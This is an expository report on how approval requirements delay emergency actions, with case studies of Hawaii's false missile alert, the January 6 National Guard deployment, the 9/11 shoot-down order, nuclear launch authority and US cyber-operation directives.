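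Other inquiries are broader. A 724-page review for Governor Gavin Newsom, published in October 2026, confirmed planning and communication failures by the city and the county but found no single failure that explains the devastation (Becker, 2026, *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*). In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a civil rights investigation into whether the county's response harmed residents unequally by race, disability or age (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *LA County's Eaton Fire Response to Be Investigated by Bonta*). Most of the lawsuits are against the power company Southern California Edison over how the fire started.

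### Hawaii: one person to start, 38 minutes to correct

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "This is not a drill." A supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had played a recorded message as a drill for the staff, and one officer thought the threat was real. He selected the live alert in the software and confirmed his choice on the next screen, without needing a colleague's approval.

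By 8:10, the military's Pacific Command had confirmed to the agency that there was no missile, and staff canceled the alert within a few minutes. Canceling stopped the system from sending the alert to more phones, but it did not tell people already hiding in bathtubs and storm drains that the alert was false. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 and sent one to phones and broadcasters at 8:45, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

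Hawaii's correction of its false missile alert took longer partly because staff sought approval they didn't need. They were unsure whether they could use the federal alert system to announce a false alarm, so they checked with FEMA at about 8:30, although the state already had the authority. They also had to write the correction because no text had been prepared. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* describes how calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's few staff. Saturated networks also kept officials from reaching each other. Governor David Ige did not repost the agency's message until 8:24 because he didn't know his Twitter password, according to MPR News (2018).

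Giving every officer the right to stop the alert would not have prevented the panic, because the message reached phones within seconds. Once a mistaken alert is out, it has to be corrected with a second message, and requiring the same approvals for that message would delay the correction. Corrections should therefore have separate approval rules from initial alerts.

After the false missile alert in Hawaii, the agency required two qualified officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. It also prepared a correction message in advance and required that supervisors know about drills beforehand. The two-person rule would very likely have prevented the false alert, because the other officers in the room understood that they were in an exercise. It would also have added little delay, since the second officer was a few steps away. But Hawaii expected residents to have about 12 minutes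 between an alert and a missile's arrival, so even one minute spent on a second signature would use a twelfth of their time. One officer should be able to send the prepared correction alone, because a second signature would delay it and a correction can hardly do harm once the military has confirmed that no missile is coming.

### Do people ignore warnings after a false alarm?

A false warning immediately causes fear, crowded roads and lost work, but the more serious worry is that people will ignore the next one. In the FCC's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), a commission official told the Senate that false alerts can weaken public trust and so endanger people in real emergencies.

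The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from thousands of tornadoes with the recent false alarm rate in the same area. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although residents knew little about their county's actual rate. This makes it less certain that distrust was the reason, since people would have to notice false alarms to lose trust because of them. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways.

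The effect of false alarms seems weaker for evacuations. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked coastal residents of the Carolinas about Bertha and Fran, two hurricanes that came less than two months apart in 1996. Many had left for Bertha, which turned out to be a false alarm for South Carolina, but few gave the false alarm as a reason for their decision about Fran. People may accept a mistaken warning more readily when it was about a real storm that turned away than when it was about a missile that never existed.

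These studies measure the effect of repeated false alarms, and one more false alarm would barely change the overall rate. But people can die the same night if a warning is late. In separate work, Simmons and Sutter found that tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced deaths, so a ten-minute delay could remove most of the benefit.

### When a second signature is worth the wait

Suppose that a share *q* of proposed warnings are mistakes, that a second officer catches a share *c* of those, and that the check takes *m* minutes. Let *F* be the harm from a false warning and *D* the harm from each minute's delay of a real one. The check is worth having if

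*q* × *c* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *m* × *D*

If one proposed flood warning in 100 is a mistake and the second officer catches 80 percent of mistakes in one minute, the check is worthwhile only if a false warning does at least as much harm as delaying a real one by about two hours. If the check takes 25 minutes, the equivalent delay is more than two days, which is hard to believe for any flood warning. Missile alerts in Hawaii are at the other extreme because almost every message that reaches the officers is a drill. If 99 of 100 proposed alerts are mistakes, the one-minute check is worthwhile even if a false alarm does no more harm than a one-second delay in a real attack. The formula leaves out real warnings that the second officer wrongly blocks. It also treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, which is wrong when people have only 12 minutes to act.

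The value of *c* depends on the kind of mistake. A colleague can notice that a message is a drill, names the wrong town or lacks a date, but usually knows no more than the first officer about where a fire will go. Some errors are invisible to both. Two days after the Eaton fire began, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning for a different fire to nearly 10 million people instead of one district. A second person looking at the same map would have approved the warning. Congressional investigators concluded that staff had drawn the right area and that the software had probably failed to pass it on.

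A second signature therefore makes most sense for statewide warnings that officials rehearse often and almost never send for real, provided the second officer is in the same room. For a flood or a fire, officials would do better to agree on the wording and triggers in advance and let the duty officer send the message alone. If they still want a check, they can have the warning go out after a minute or two unless a colleague objects.

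## Authority to send troops, shoot down aircraft and launch nuclear weapons

Governments let only a few senior officials authorize some uses of force, and those officials may be asleep, traveling or in a meeting when their consent is needed. A long and bitterly disputed delay in getting such consent occurred during the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

State governors can send out their own National Guard, as many did after Katrina. Washington, D.C., has no governor, so its Guard answers to the President. Since 1969, Presidents have delegated day-to-day control to the Secretary of Defense, who had passed it on to the Secretary of the Army. On January 6, Christopher Miller was Acting Secretary of Defense and Ryan McCarthy was Secretary of the Army. The D.C. Guard's commander, Major General William Walker, reported to McCarthy.

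### The Capitol on January 6, 2021

Steven Sund, the chief of the Capitol Police, could not request National Guard troops without the consent of the Capitol Police Board, whose members included the House and Senate sergeants at arms. He raised the subject with both of them on January 3. The January 6th Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th* reports that Sund took their answers as a refusal, although he conceded that neither had told him he could not have the Guard. Paul Irving, the House sergeant at arms, remembered all three agreeing that they didn't need it.

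The city's mayor, Muriel Bowser, asked for soldiers only to direct traffic and manage crowds at Metro stations. Miller approved 340 of them on January 4, but they could not have batons or helmets, or confront protesters, without his personal authorization. McCarthy added that a quick reaction force of 40 could move only as a last resort, and only after he had seen a "concept of operations", a plan of what the soldiers would do. None of the soldiers could go east of Ninth Street, which kept them away from the Capitol.

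The main times on January 6 come from the select committee and the Committee on House Administration's *National Guard Timeline*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:53 p.m. | Rioters break through the outer police line |
| 12:58 | Sund asks Irving for the Guard, by Sund's account |
| 1:49 | Sund calls Walker, who alerts the Army |
| 2:10 | Sund learns that the Capitol Police Board has approved |
| 2:12 | Rioters enter the building |
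| 2:30 | Sund and city officials plead with Army generals by phone |
| 3:04 | Miller gives his approval |
| 3:48 | McCarthy leaves the Pentagon to draw up a plan at city police headquarters |
| about 4:30 | Miller approves the plan |
| 4:35 | McCarthy's order to go, which Walker says he never received |
| 5:08 | The Army's chief of staff tells Walker to go |
| 5:15 | The soldiers' buses leave |
| 5:20 to 5:55 | The soldiers arrive, at a time that depends on the source |

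Walker told Congress that approval took 3 hours and 19 minutes, a figure many accounts repeat. Just Security's *The Official and Unofficial Timeline of Defense Department Actions on January 6* explains that he counted from 1:49, when he passed on Sund's request, to 5:08, when he received permission to deploy. That excludes the time before Sund called him and the soldiers' journey. Almost five hours passed between when Sund says he made his first request and the latest arrival time.

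Miller's approval took the first 75 of Walker's 199 minutes. McCarthy's telephone calls, travel and planning took the next 91, and the last 33 passed between the disputed order and the one Walker acknowledges.

Officials still disagree about what Miller approved at 3:04. Miller says Walker could have sent soldiers to the Capitol from then on, and he wants to know why Walker didn't. McCarthy thought the decision to send them was now his. A senior Pentagon official testified that Miller had authorized only mobilization, which calls soldiers from home to the armory, and not deployment, which sends them out. Because nobody had made the scope of the first approval clear, McCarthy went back to Miller for another one 86 minutes later.

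It is also unclear whether Walker received an order at 4:35. McCarthy says that Brigadier General Christopher LaNeve gave it to Walker by telephone on McCarthy's behalf. LaNeve says that McCarthy gave it himself. Walker denies that the call took place and says he would not have taken an order from LaNeve anyway. His aide's notes for 4:37 give LaNeve's name and the place where the soldiers should go, so some information had probably reached Walker's headquarters, but nobody there treated it as an order. At 5:08 General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, walked past a video screen and was surprised to see Walker still sitting there.

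### How much earlier the Guard could have left

The authorization delay was shorter than 3 hours and 19 minutes, because the soldiers were not ready at 1:49. Colonel Craig Hunter, the senior Guard officer on the streets, told the quick reaction force at 2:17 to put on its gear and board a bus, and by 2:50 he had confirmation that it was ready. Walker says he would have sent soldiers as soon as he spoke to Sund. The missing approvals therefore held up a ready force for 2 hours and 18 minutes, from 2:50 to 5:08. If Walker had been free to order preparations at 1:49, the force might have been ready by about 2:22, which would make the delay 2 hours and 46 minutes.

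Hunter estimated that, with permission, he could have had about 135 soldiers walking toward the Capitol by 3:40 p.m. By the time soldiers arrived, most of the fighting was over, and the police used them to guard people under arrest. Officers had been fighting at a tunnel entrance on the west side until about 5 p.m. Soldiers sent earlier could have relieved some of them, though a force of that size would not have ended the riot by itself.

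The restrictions also deprived McCarthy of information that he later agreed could have sped up his approval. Guard officers had quietly loaded riot gear, including the forbidden batons, into their vehicles, and the quick reaction force had trained for a riot without telling the Army's leaders. McCarthy therefore believed that the soldiers were equipped only for traffic duty.

Walker considered sending the soldiers without permission and resigning the next day, but his lawyer advised against it. Miller later said that an officer in Walker's position should act even if it meant losing his job, and that he had launched such forces without approval himself. Pentagon rules let commanders act alone in some extreme emergencies. But Walker had recently received two letters with instructions not to move, and he said he would have gone if he hadn't received them. The emergency authority was of little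 use to him because the letters gave him reason to think his superiors had just withdrawn it.

### The same chain in the summer of 2020

The number of layers alone cannot explain the delay. In the summer of 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, requests for the D.C. Guard went through the same two offices. McCarthy was already Secretary of the Army, and Mark Esper was Secretary of Defense. The select committee found that approval ran smoothly. McCarthy wanted the Guard on the streets, came to the armory every day with his staff and approved requests verbally, standing next to Walker.

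In January the chain of command was the same, but McCarthy was in a different building and was reluctant to act without a written plan. He had concluded that fast spoken orders were dangerous after a pilot misunderstood his mission in June 2020 and low-flying Guard helicopters frightened protesters. He and Miller also feared that soldiers near the Capitol would look like part of an attempt to overturn the election. Several people on the 2:30 call remember an Army general, Walter Piatt, objecting to the "optics" of sending soldiers, though Piatt doesn't recall using the word.

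The comparison is imperfect because Miller had replaced Esper by January, and the summer protests lasted for weeks, which gave everyone time to practice. It also doesn't show that the two layers of approval were harmless, since McCarthy's doubts would not have mattered if Walker had been in sole charge. The same layers took little time when McCarthy was nearby and willing, and hours when he was neither, so the number of signatures would have been a poor guide to the wait in either case.

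### Three official verdicts

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021) was the most favorable to the Pentagon. According to Dai's summary in *What Does the Defense Department Inspector General Report About Jan. 6* (2021), the inspector general concluded that officials "did not delay or obstruct" the response and needed the three hours to work out numbers, equipment and orders. The inspector general also found that McCarthy had to give Walker the final order twice. Walker called the report inaccurate and "sloppy work", and his former lawyer, Colonel Earl Matthews, wrote a 36-page rebuttal.

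The select committee, which had a Democratic majority, called the delay "unnecessary and unacceptable" but found no evidence that anyone had intended it. It blamed military procedure, caution and the new approval rules.

The House Administration Subcommittee on Oversight's *Interim Report* (2024), written by its Republican majority, concluded that McCarthy used the required plan to delay the Guard on purpose. It notes that he had watched the Guard rehearse for riots, that he drew up the plan without the Guard or the Capitol Police, and that nobody has produced a copy. At 3:18 he told congressional leaders that the Guard was on its way, although Walker had no order to send it. The subcommittee also faults Miller for ignoring President Trump's instruction on January 3 to make sure January 6 was safe. Miller says that Trump never ordered him to deploy the Guard, but he also felt that he already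 had all the authority he needed, so a missing presidential approval did not cause the delay.

The inspector general's defense is hard to accept, because the soldiers used nothing that the planning produced and instead followed arrangements that Hunter had made with the police by about 3:10. The case that the delay was deliberate is weaker than the case that the planning wasted time. McCarthy did not know about Hunter's arrangements, and witnesses describe him running to Miller's office and saying, out of breath, that they had to go. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw nobody "trying to throw sand in the gearbox".

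The dispute continues. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Loudermilk Highlights DoD IG Report Flaws* (2024), McCarthy changed his account of who relayed his orders. In March, the Select Subcommittee to Investigate the Remaining Questions Surrounding January 6, 2021 (2026) asked the Pentagon's current inspector general to reopen the matter and issue a corrected report.

### Changes to the rules

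In December 2021 Congress passed the Capitol Police Emergency Assistance Act, which lets the chief of the Capitol Police request the Guard in an emergency without the board's prior approval. By Sund's account, he waited 71 minutes for that approval, starting at 12:58. He called Walker at 1:49, before it came, so the new law would have saved him 51 minutes. Irving remembers a first call shortly before 1:30 that mentioned only a possible request, which would make the saving about 20 minutes.

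The law did not remove the Pentagon's approval, which took much longer. Miller's successor, Lloyd Austin, shortened that part of the chain later the same month. The Secretary of Defense, instead of the Secretary of the Army, now decides on the city's requests for help within 48 hours or for soldiers to do police work. That should keep the confusion over which secretary had final authority from happening again, as long as the Secretary of Defense is easy to reach.

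### The shoot-down order on September 11

On September 11, 2001, the order to shoot down hijacked airliners came after the last of the four had crashed. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) reconstructs the morning from tapes, radar data and logs. Under the rules then, only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order the military to shoot down an airliner. Even to get a fighter escort, air traffic controllers had to send a request through the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to the Pentagon, where the Secretary of Defense's office had to approve it before it reached NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command.

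People skipped the chain of approval for the first plane. The FAA's Boston center telephoned NORAD's northeastern sector directly at about 8:38 a.m. The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch fighters. Arnold told him to go ahead and said they would get the authority later. The fighters received their order at 8:46, just before the plane hit the World Trade Center. The military had eight or nine minutes' warning of this crash, more than it had for any of the other three.

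United 93, the last plane, crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. NORAD's sector did not learn of the hijacking until 10:07, although FAA headquarters had known for half an hour. Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, gave the shoot-down order between about 10:10 and 10:15, after an aide told him a plane was 80 miles away. The aide was probably describing United 93, whose projected path still appeared on an FAA display. Cheney called President Bush at 10:18 to confirm the order. Both men said Bush had already given permission in a call at around 10:00. The commission found no documentary evidence of that call, but the records were incomplete.

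The order reached the northeastern sector in a chat message at 10:31, 16 to 21 minutes after Cheney gave it. The officers there did not pass it to their pilots over Washington and New York. Marr said he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Leaders in Washington believed these pilots had permission to fire, but the pilots had instructions only to identify planes by type and tail number. Fighters from nearby Andrews Air Force Base, which began taking off at 10:38, did have permission to fire. The Secret Service had passed it to their commander outside the normal chain of command. Bush and Cheney did not know about those fighters.

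None of this delay affected the outcome. Even if Marr had been free to order a shoot-down by himself all morning, he would not have known about United 93 until four minutes after it crashed. But the delay could easily have mattered. The commission estimated that if the passengers had not fought back, the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. Fighters were overhead by then, but their pilots never received the shoot-down order.

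Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon gave two Air Force generals standing authority to order a threatening airliner shot down if there was no time to reach the President. This removes the wait for the President's approval, but rehearsal is still needed to keep an order from stopping at a headquarters because officers don't understand it.

### One person decides to launch nuclear weapons

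The President alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons. No law requires the Secretary of Defense, the generals or Congress to agree. The President would normally consult advisers first, but could end the discussion at any time. To give the order, the President uses a code from a card to prove their identity to an officer at a military command center. The command center then sends the launch crews a short coded message.

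Carrying out the order takes several people. In each underground launch center for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the message against codes from a safe and turn their keys together. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, explained that five such centers share control of 50 missiles and that any two can launch them all. This two-of-five quorum is meant to ensure that a genuine order goes through even if three crews are dead or refuse. The two-person rule within each center stops a rogue officer from launching without an order, but neither rule guards against a bad decision by the President.

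Officers must refuse an illegal order, and General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. But no one has to certify that a nuclear order is legal before it is carried out. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that two days after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senior officers to make sure he was involved in any nuclear launch. He later testified that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command, so this informal check would have let him advise against an order but not stop it.

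The usual reason for leaving the decision to one person is the short flight time of a missile. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. Satellites detect the launch within a minute or so, and officers then need several minutes to assess the warning and reach the President by phone. Carrying out the order also takes time. Blair estimated that land-based missiles could launch about five minutes after the President gives it. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. Other estimates for a long-range attack run to around ten or twelve minutes, though a submarine attack might leave no time to decide.

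The President has only those few minutes to launch land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea would survive the attack and could still retaliate hours or days later, provided that someone with authority was alive and able to reach them. Their survival weakens the argument that the President must decide within minutes, though supporters of the present system reply that an enemy may be bolder if it expects to destroy the land-based missiles in their silos.

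Joint authorization would fit badly into a six-minute window. If two more officials had to agree, and each was already on alert and took an average of two minutes to respond, the chance that both would answer in time would be about 90 percent, assuming the exponential response times used earlier. If they averaged 30 minutes, the chance would be 3 percent.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

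On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Air defense fighters took off, missile crews went on higher alert, and the President's emergency command plane departed without him. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and established within about six minutes that there was no attack.

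On June 3, 1980, a 46-cent computer chip failed in NORAD's communications equipment and began putting random numbers of incoming missiles into messages to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

The former CIA director Robert Gates writes in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting hundreds of Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before he would wake Carter, and a second call reported 2,200 missiles. A minute before he planned to call the President, he heard that other warning systems had detected no launch. Gates links the calls to the simulated attack data, but that alarm happened in the daytime, so the calls probably came in June 1980.

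Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported a fuller count of false alarms in October 1980 than inquiries into spectacular cases, which could give a skewed picture. Over 18 months, the warning system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess whether they might be an attack, and four more that led to a higher state of alert. A check that takes a few minutes is very valuable when nearly all warnings are mistakes and acting on one could start a nuclear war.

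The checks that worked compared the warning with evidence from separate instruments. A second official looking at the same screen would have seen the same 2,200 missiles and might well have agreed to retaliate. A second authorization helps here only if the person giving it has a different source of information. The officers could check the warning while crews started engines and planes took off, because those steps were reversible. Preparing during the check saved time but risked alarming the other side if it saw the preparations. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the 1979 incident.

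A six-minute check barely fits within the flight time of a missile from Russia. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine, the same check could use up all the time available for launching from silos. In that case, the safest response to an ambiguous warning is to accept the possible loss of the silo missiles and rely on the country's own submarines.

### Sharing the decision to strike first

A first strike is different because the President chooses when to begin. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes the President from those in which the President wakes the military. Minutes may matter when the President has to respond to a warning, but if the order comes without an attack, someone else usually has time to review it.

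Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman built on this difference in *The President and the Bomb* (2018), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. For an order to use nuclear weapons first, they would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the President, and the Attorney General to certify that it was legal. The procedure for retaliating against a nuclear attack would not change. Both officials would learn of the order before anyone carried it out, and an impulsive president would have to persuade or replace them, but neither would have to judge whether the strike was wise.

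A president might be able to quickly replace officials who refused to certify an order. When President Nixon wanted to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor in October 1973, the two most senior officials at the Justice Department refused and left their posts, and the third dismissed him, all in one evening. Certification would thus delay a determined president by hours at most, though a few hours and two resignations would give Congress, the cabinet and the generals a chance to react. Certification would be a weaker check on a president whose appointees agree with him, or one whose order is reckless but arguably legal.

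Some lawyers object that Congress cannot make the commander in chief's orders depend on his subordinates. Betts and Waxman's proposal is less vulnerable to this objection than a bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Checking that an order is genuine and legal is closer to the military's existing duties than asking another branch of government for permission. The courts have never settled how much Congress can restrict the president's authority to give such orders.

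The certifiers may also be hard to reach. If each can be reached 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, both can be reached only 81 percent of the time. If each has an equally reachable deputy, the chance of reaching someone for both roles rises to 98 percent. An enemy could try to kill the certifiers, but a nuclear attack that did so would also end the certification requirement, which applies only to striking first.

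The objection about deterrence is harder to answer. The United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies against an overwhelming conventional or biological attack. Allies might trust that commitment less if two more officials could delay a launch. But such a war would normally develop over days, and two certifications could take under an hour, so the loss of speed would be small. A preemptive strike on an enemy who seems about to launch is a harder case. It counts as a first strike, but the President may have only minutes to decide, and the evidence may be no better than it was in 1980. Supporters of sole authority think requiring a second approval would be most dangerous in this situation, while their critics think this is when it would be most needed.

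## Approval of cyber attacks and of cyber defense

Military hackers may spend months getting into a foreign network, then suddenly lose access when its owner installs an update. Waiting for approval can therefore have no effect on a cyber attack or ruin it, depending on when the approval comes. Defenders work on their own networks, so they do not need a foreign government's consent, but they often need several colleagues to agree before disconnecting an important system that an intruder has entered.

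### The 2012 directive

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012, and the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked it the next year. It covered operations that disrupt, damage or manipulate computers outside the government's own networks. Most spying and the defense of government networks stayed under existing rules.

The President had to approve any operation that a department head thought reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage, retaliation or harm to foreign relations. For other operations, the department in charge had to coordinate with the State Department, the Justice Department, the intelligence agencies and others. Policy disputes could go to a working group, then to a more senior committee, then to the departments' deputy heads and finally to their heads. With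 some exceptions, the government also needed the consent of any country where it expected an operation to have effects.

In practice, PPD-20 seems to have given every department a veto, although nothing in the directive granted one. *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology* (Corn, 2021) quotes Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff, who said that "anyone could stop the process at any point". A department that objected could send the matter up to the next committee and keep it there, so a duty to consult had in effect become a requirement for joint authorization.

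Under PPD-20's emergency override, the Secretary of Defense could act without the President's approval against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack if there was no time to ask. The action had to be defensive, nonlethal and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the Secretary had to report it afterwards. Commanders could also use cyber attacks that were part of a military action the President had already approved.

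### Speed before and after 2018

Gary Corn, Cyber Command's top lawyer until 2019, writes that deliberations before 2018 took months to years. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, found the process "frozen solid", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told CyberScoop that the State Department had taken a long time to agree to joint operations.

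These accounts agree, but most come from people who wanted the Pentagon to have more freedom, and none gives dates for a set of requests. Some of the months spent on approval may also not have delayed the attacks. PPD-20 warned that an attack could take considerable time and effort to prepare if the hackers did not already have access to the target. If the hackers need six months to get in and the committees take four to approve the attack, approval adds no delay, provided that the hackers are allowed to start before it is granted.

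In 2016, for example, the departments disagreed about an operation against the Islamic State. Cyber Command planned to delete the group's propaganda and lock its members out of their accounts, but many of the files were on servers in friendly countries. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon wanted to proceed without telling those countries, while the State Department, the CIA and the FBI feared that surprising them would damage cooperation. The operation went ahead that November. Some of the propaganda soon reappeared elsewhere, so however long the argument delayed the operation, a faster decision alone would not have made the result last.

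In August 2018, President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is still secret. Pentagon lawyer Paul Ney said in 2020 that it allows the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" for urgent military operations to the Secretary of Defense. Corn adds that the official who receives the delegation, rather than the White House, also runs the coordination with other departments. Other departments can still object, but they can no longer hold up an operation by keeping the dispute in committee. The President still decides some matters, though the public doesn't know which.

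Officials say that approval became much faster. Grant Schneider, a White House cybersecurity official, called the new process "far more streamlined" in WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* (2019). Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting head, made the strongest claim at the Senate Armed Services Committee's April 2025 hearing on the *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*. He said that NSPM-13 had increased the command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold".

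Hartman gave no starting figure and no approval times. The comparison also reflects changes other than the new directive. Cyber Command's 133 teams reached full strength only in May 2018, and that August Congress passed a law that removed some legal doubts by treating cyber operations as a traditional military activity. A larger force with clearer legal authority would have run more operations even under the old directive.

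An increase in operations doesn't prove that results improved. Just before the 2018 elections, Cyber Command reportedly knocked a Russian "troll farm" offline, and supporters of NSPM-13 often cite this as a success. Schneider doubted that such attacks would make Russia give up its own. In *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026), experts say that cyber operations may have contributed to blackouts during the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain them. The government hasn't published the information needed to judge NSPM-13: what each operation achieved, what intelligence losses and diplomatic trouble it caused, and how many bad operations the old process had stopped.

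By September 2026, approval may no longer have been the main limit on US cyber attacks. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, said that month that demand for cyber operations far exceeded supply. If commanders are waiting for teams and tools, faster approval will not lead to many more attacks.

### The State Department's objections and the 2022 compromise

The dispute over NSPM-13 was largely about third countries. To stop a Russian operation, American hackers may have to break into a server in an uninvolved country that doesn't know the server is there. The State Department wanted more say over whether to tell that country. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* reports that some allies, especially France, disliked American operations on their networks and feared that these would draw them into a conflict.

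Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, also argued for wider review because other countries can claim the right to do whatever the United States does, and because some attacks destroy equipment rather than only interrupting a service. He proposed that the review become broader and more senior as these risks grow. Intelligence agencies have their own reason to object to an attack, because it can reveal access they were using to spy.

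*President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) quotes a Washington Post report that the original NSPM-13 let the Pentagon override the State Department's objections without explaining itself or telling the White House. The Biden administration negotiated a revision during 2022. The Pentagon kept most of its powers but had to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and other agencies got a formal process for raising disputes. The revised memorandum went to President Biden that November. Like the original, it is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether an unresolved dispute stops an operation or is only recorded.

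Corn warned that case-by-case decisions at the White House would defeat the purpose of delegation. That is a good objection for an operation that has to start within hours, but a weaker one for an operation that takes months to prepare, because the White House can review the plan during that time. Herb Lin, a researcher at Stanford, thought the choice between the President and the Pentagon too crude. Since attackers can make a cyber operation's effects as small as they like, he would have the President approve only the few operations with strategic consequences, such as any that might affect an enemy's control of its nuclear weapons. He also wanted more published about which operations need the President's approval.

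The pressure for speed has since grown. At her confirmation hearing in May 2025, Sutton promised to re-evaluate NSPM-13 because cyber attacks were getting faster and AI would change them further, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*.

### Two approvers for private companies

On August 12, 2026, President Trump ordered a program that lets vetted American companies take part in hacking foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts two directors in charge, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. No one may act on a company's proposed operation until the directors have reviewed it and approved it in writing. They cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to an armed attack.

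The wording leaves some doubt about whether this is joint authorization. One clause lets each director approve operations by their own department's staff "after coordination with each other", which could mean only that they must consult. Another requires written approval from "the Program Executive Directors", in the plural. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reads it as requiring approval from both. It also notes that the companies might only propose and support operations, while government staff carry them out.

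*Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes similarities between the new program's approval process and NSPM-13's. But NSPM-13 gave the decision to one secretary, while the new program has two directors and must also check for conflicts with the State, Treasury and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies. The public text sets no time limit for these steps, though it calls for standard templates and automation. A secret annex covers part of the workflow.

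Proposals could also queue up, because two directors have to read them all. Companies may sign commercial agreements with businesses and local governments that want criminals stopped, which gives them a reason to propose many operations. Jason Kitka, formerly of Cyber Command, called the plan "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats" in CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo*. It is also possible that too few companies will take part. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at the largest firms to stay away because the legal risks are so poorly defined.

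DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in mid-October, two months after the order, the administration was still working to fill the program's leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies. If the rule does require two directors, an empty post stops every operation.

### From the first alert to disconnection

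The defenders' chain of approval is usually inside one organization. In a hypothetical example, an analyst at a hospital group notices at 3:00 a.m. that a server with patient records is sending data to an unfamiliar address. She checks for an innocent explanation, since most alerts are false, and at 3:20 she calls the incident lead, who runs the response. By 3:30 he is convinced that the server should be disconnected. He is the first competent official, so the authorization delay starts at 3:30.

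He then calls the system owner, the manager responsible for the work the server supports. She knows nurses on six wards use the server to check drug doses, and she wants time to print the lists. A lawyer asks whether disconnecting it would destroy evidence or break a contract, and whether the hospital must inform regulators. Finally, an executive has to accept the disruption.

The number of people who must agree usually grows with the disruption:

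| Step | Who typically agrees | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block an internet address | Analyst | Almost none |
| Isolate one laptop | Analyst or incident lead | One person stops work |
| Disable a senior employee's account | Incident lead and a manager | Some delay and embarrassment |
| Disconnect an important server | System owner as well | A department stops work |
| Disconnect the whole organization | Lawyers and executives as well | Customers or patients lose service |

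Disconnecting a system is certain to do immediate harm, mostly to people outside the security team, while the harm from the intruder is still uncertain. Restarting the system may take days. Disconnecting one server can also alert an intruder who has access to others, so the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defense, advises victims to isolate systems in a coordinated way.

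The system owner's approval is probably worth more than the others, because she knows things about the wards that the incident lead cannot see on a screen. The lawyer and the executive could often be told of the decision as it happens instead of having to approve it. NIST's 2012 guide to handling incidents recommended deciding beforehand how to contain them and stating in policy whether the response team may disconnect equipment. A policy that permits this gives the security team standing authority to do it.

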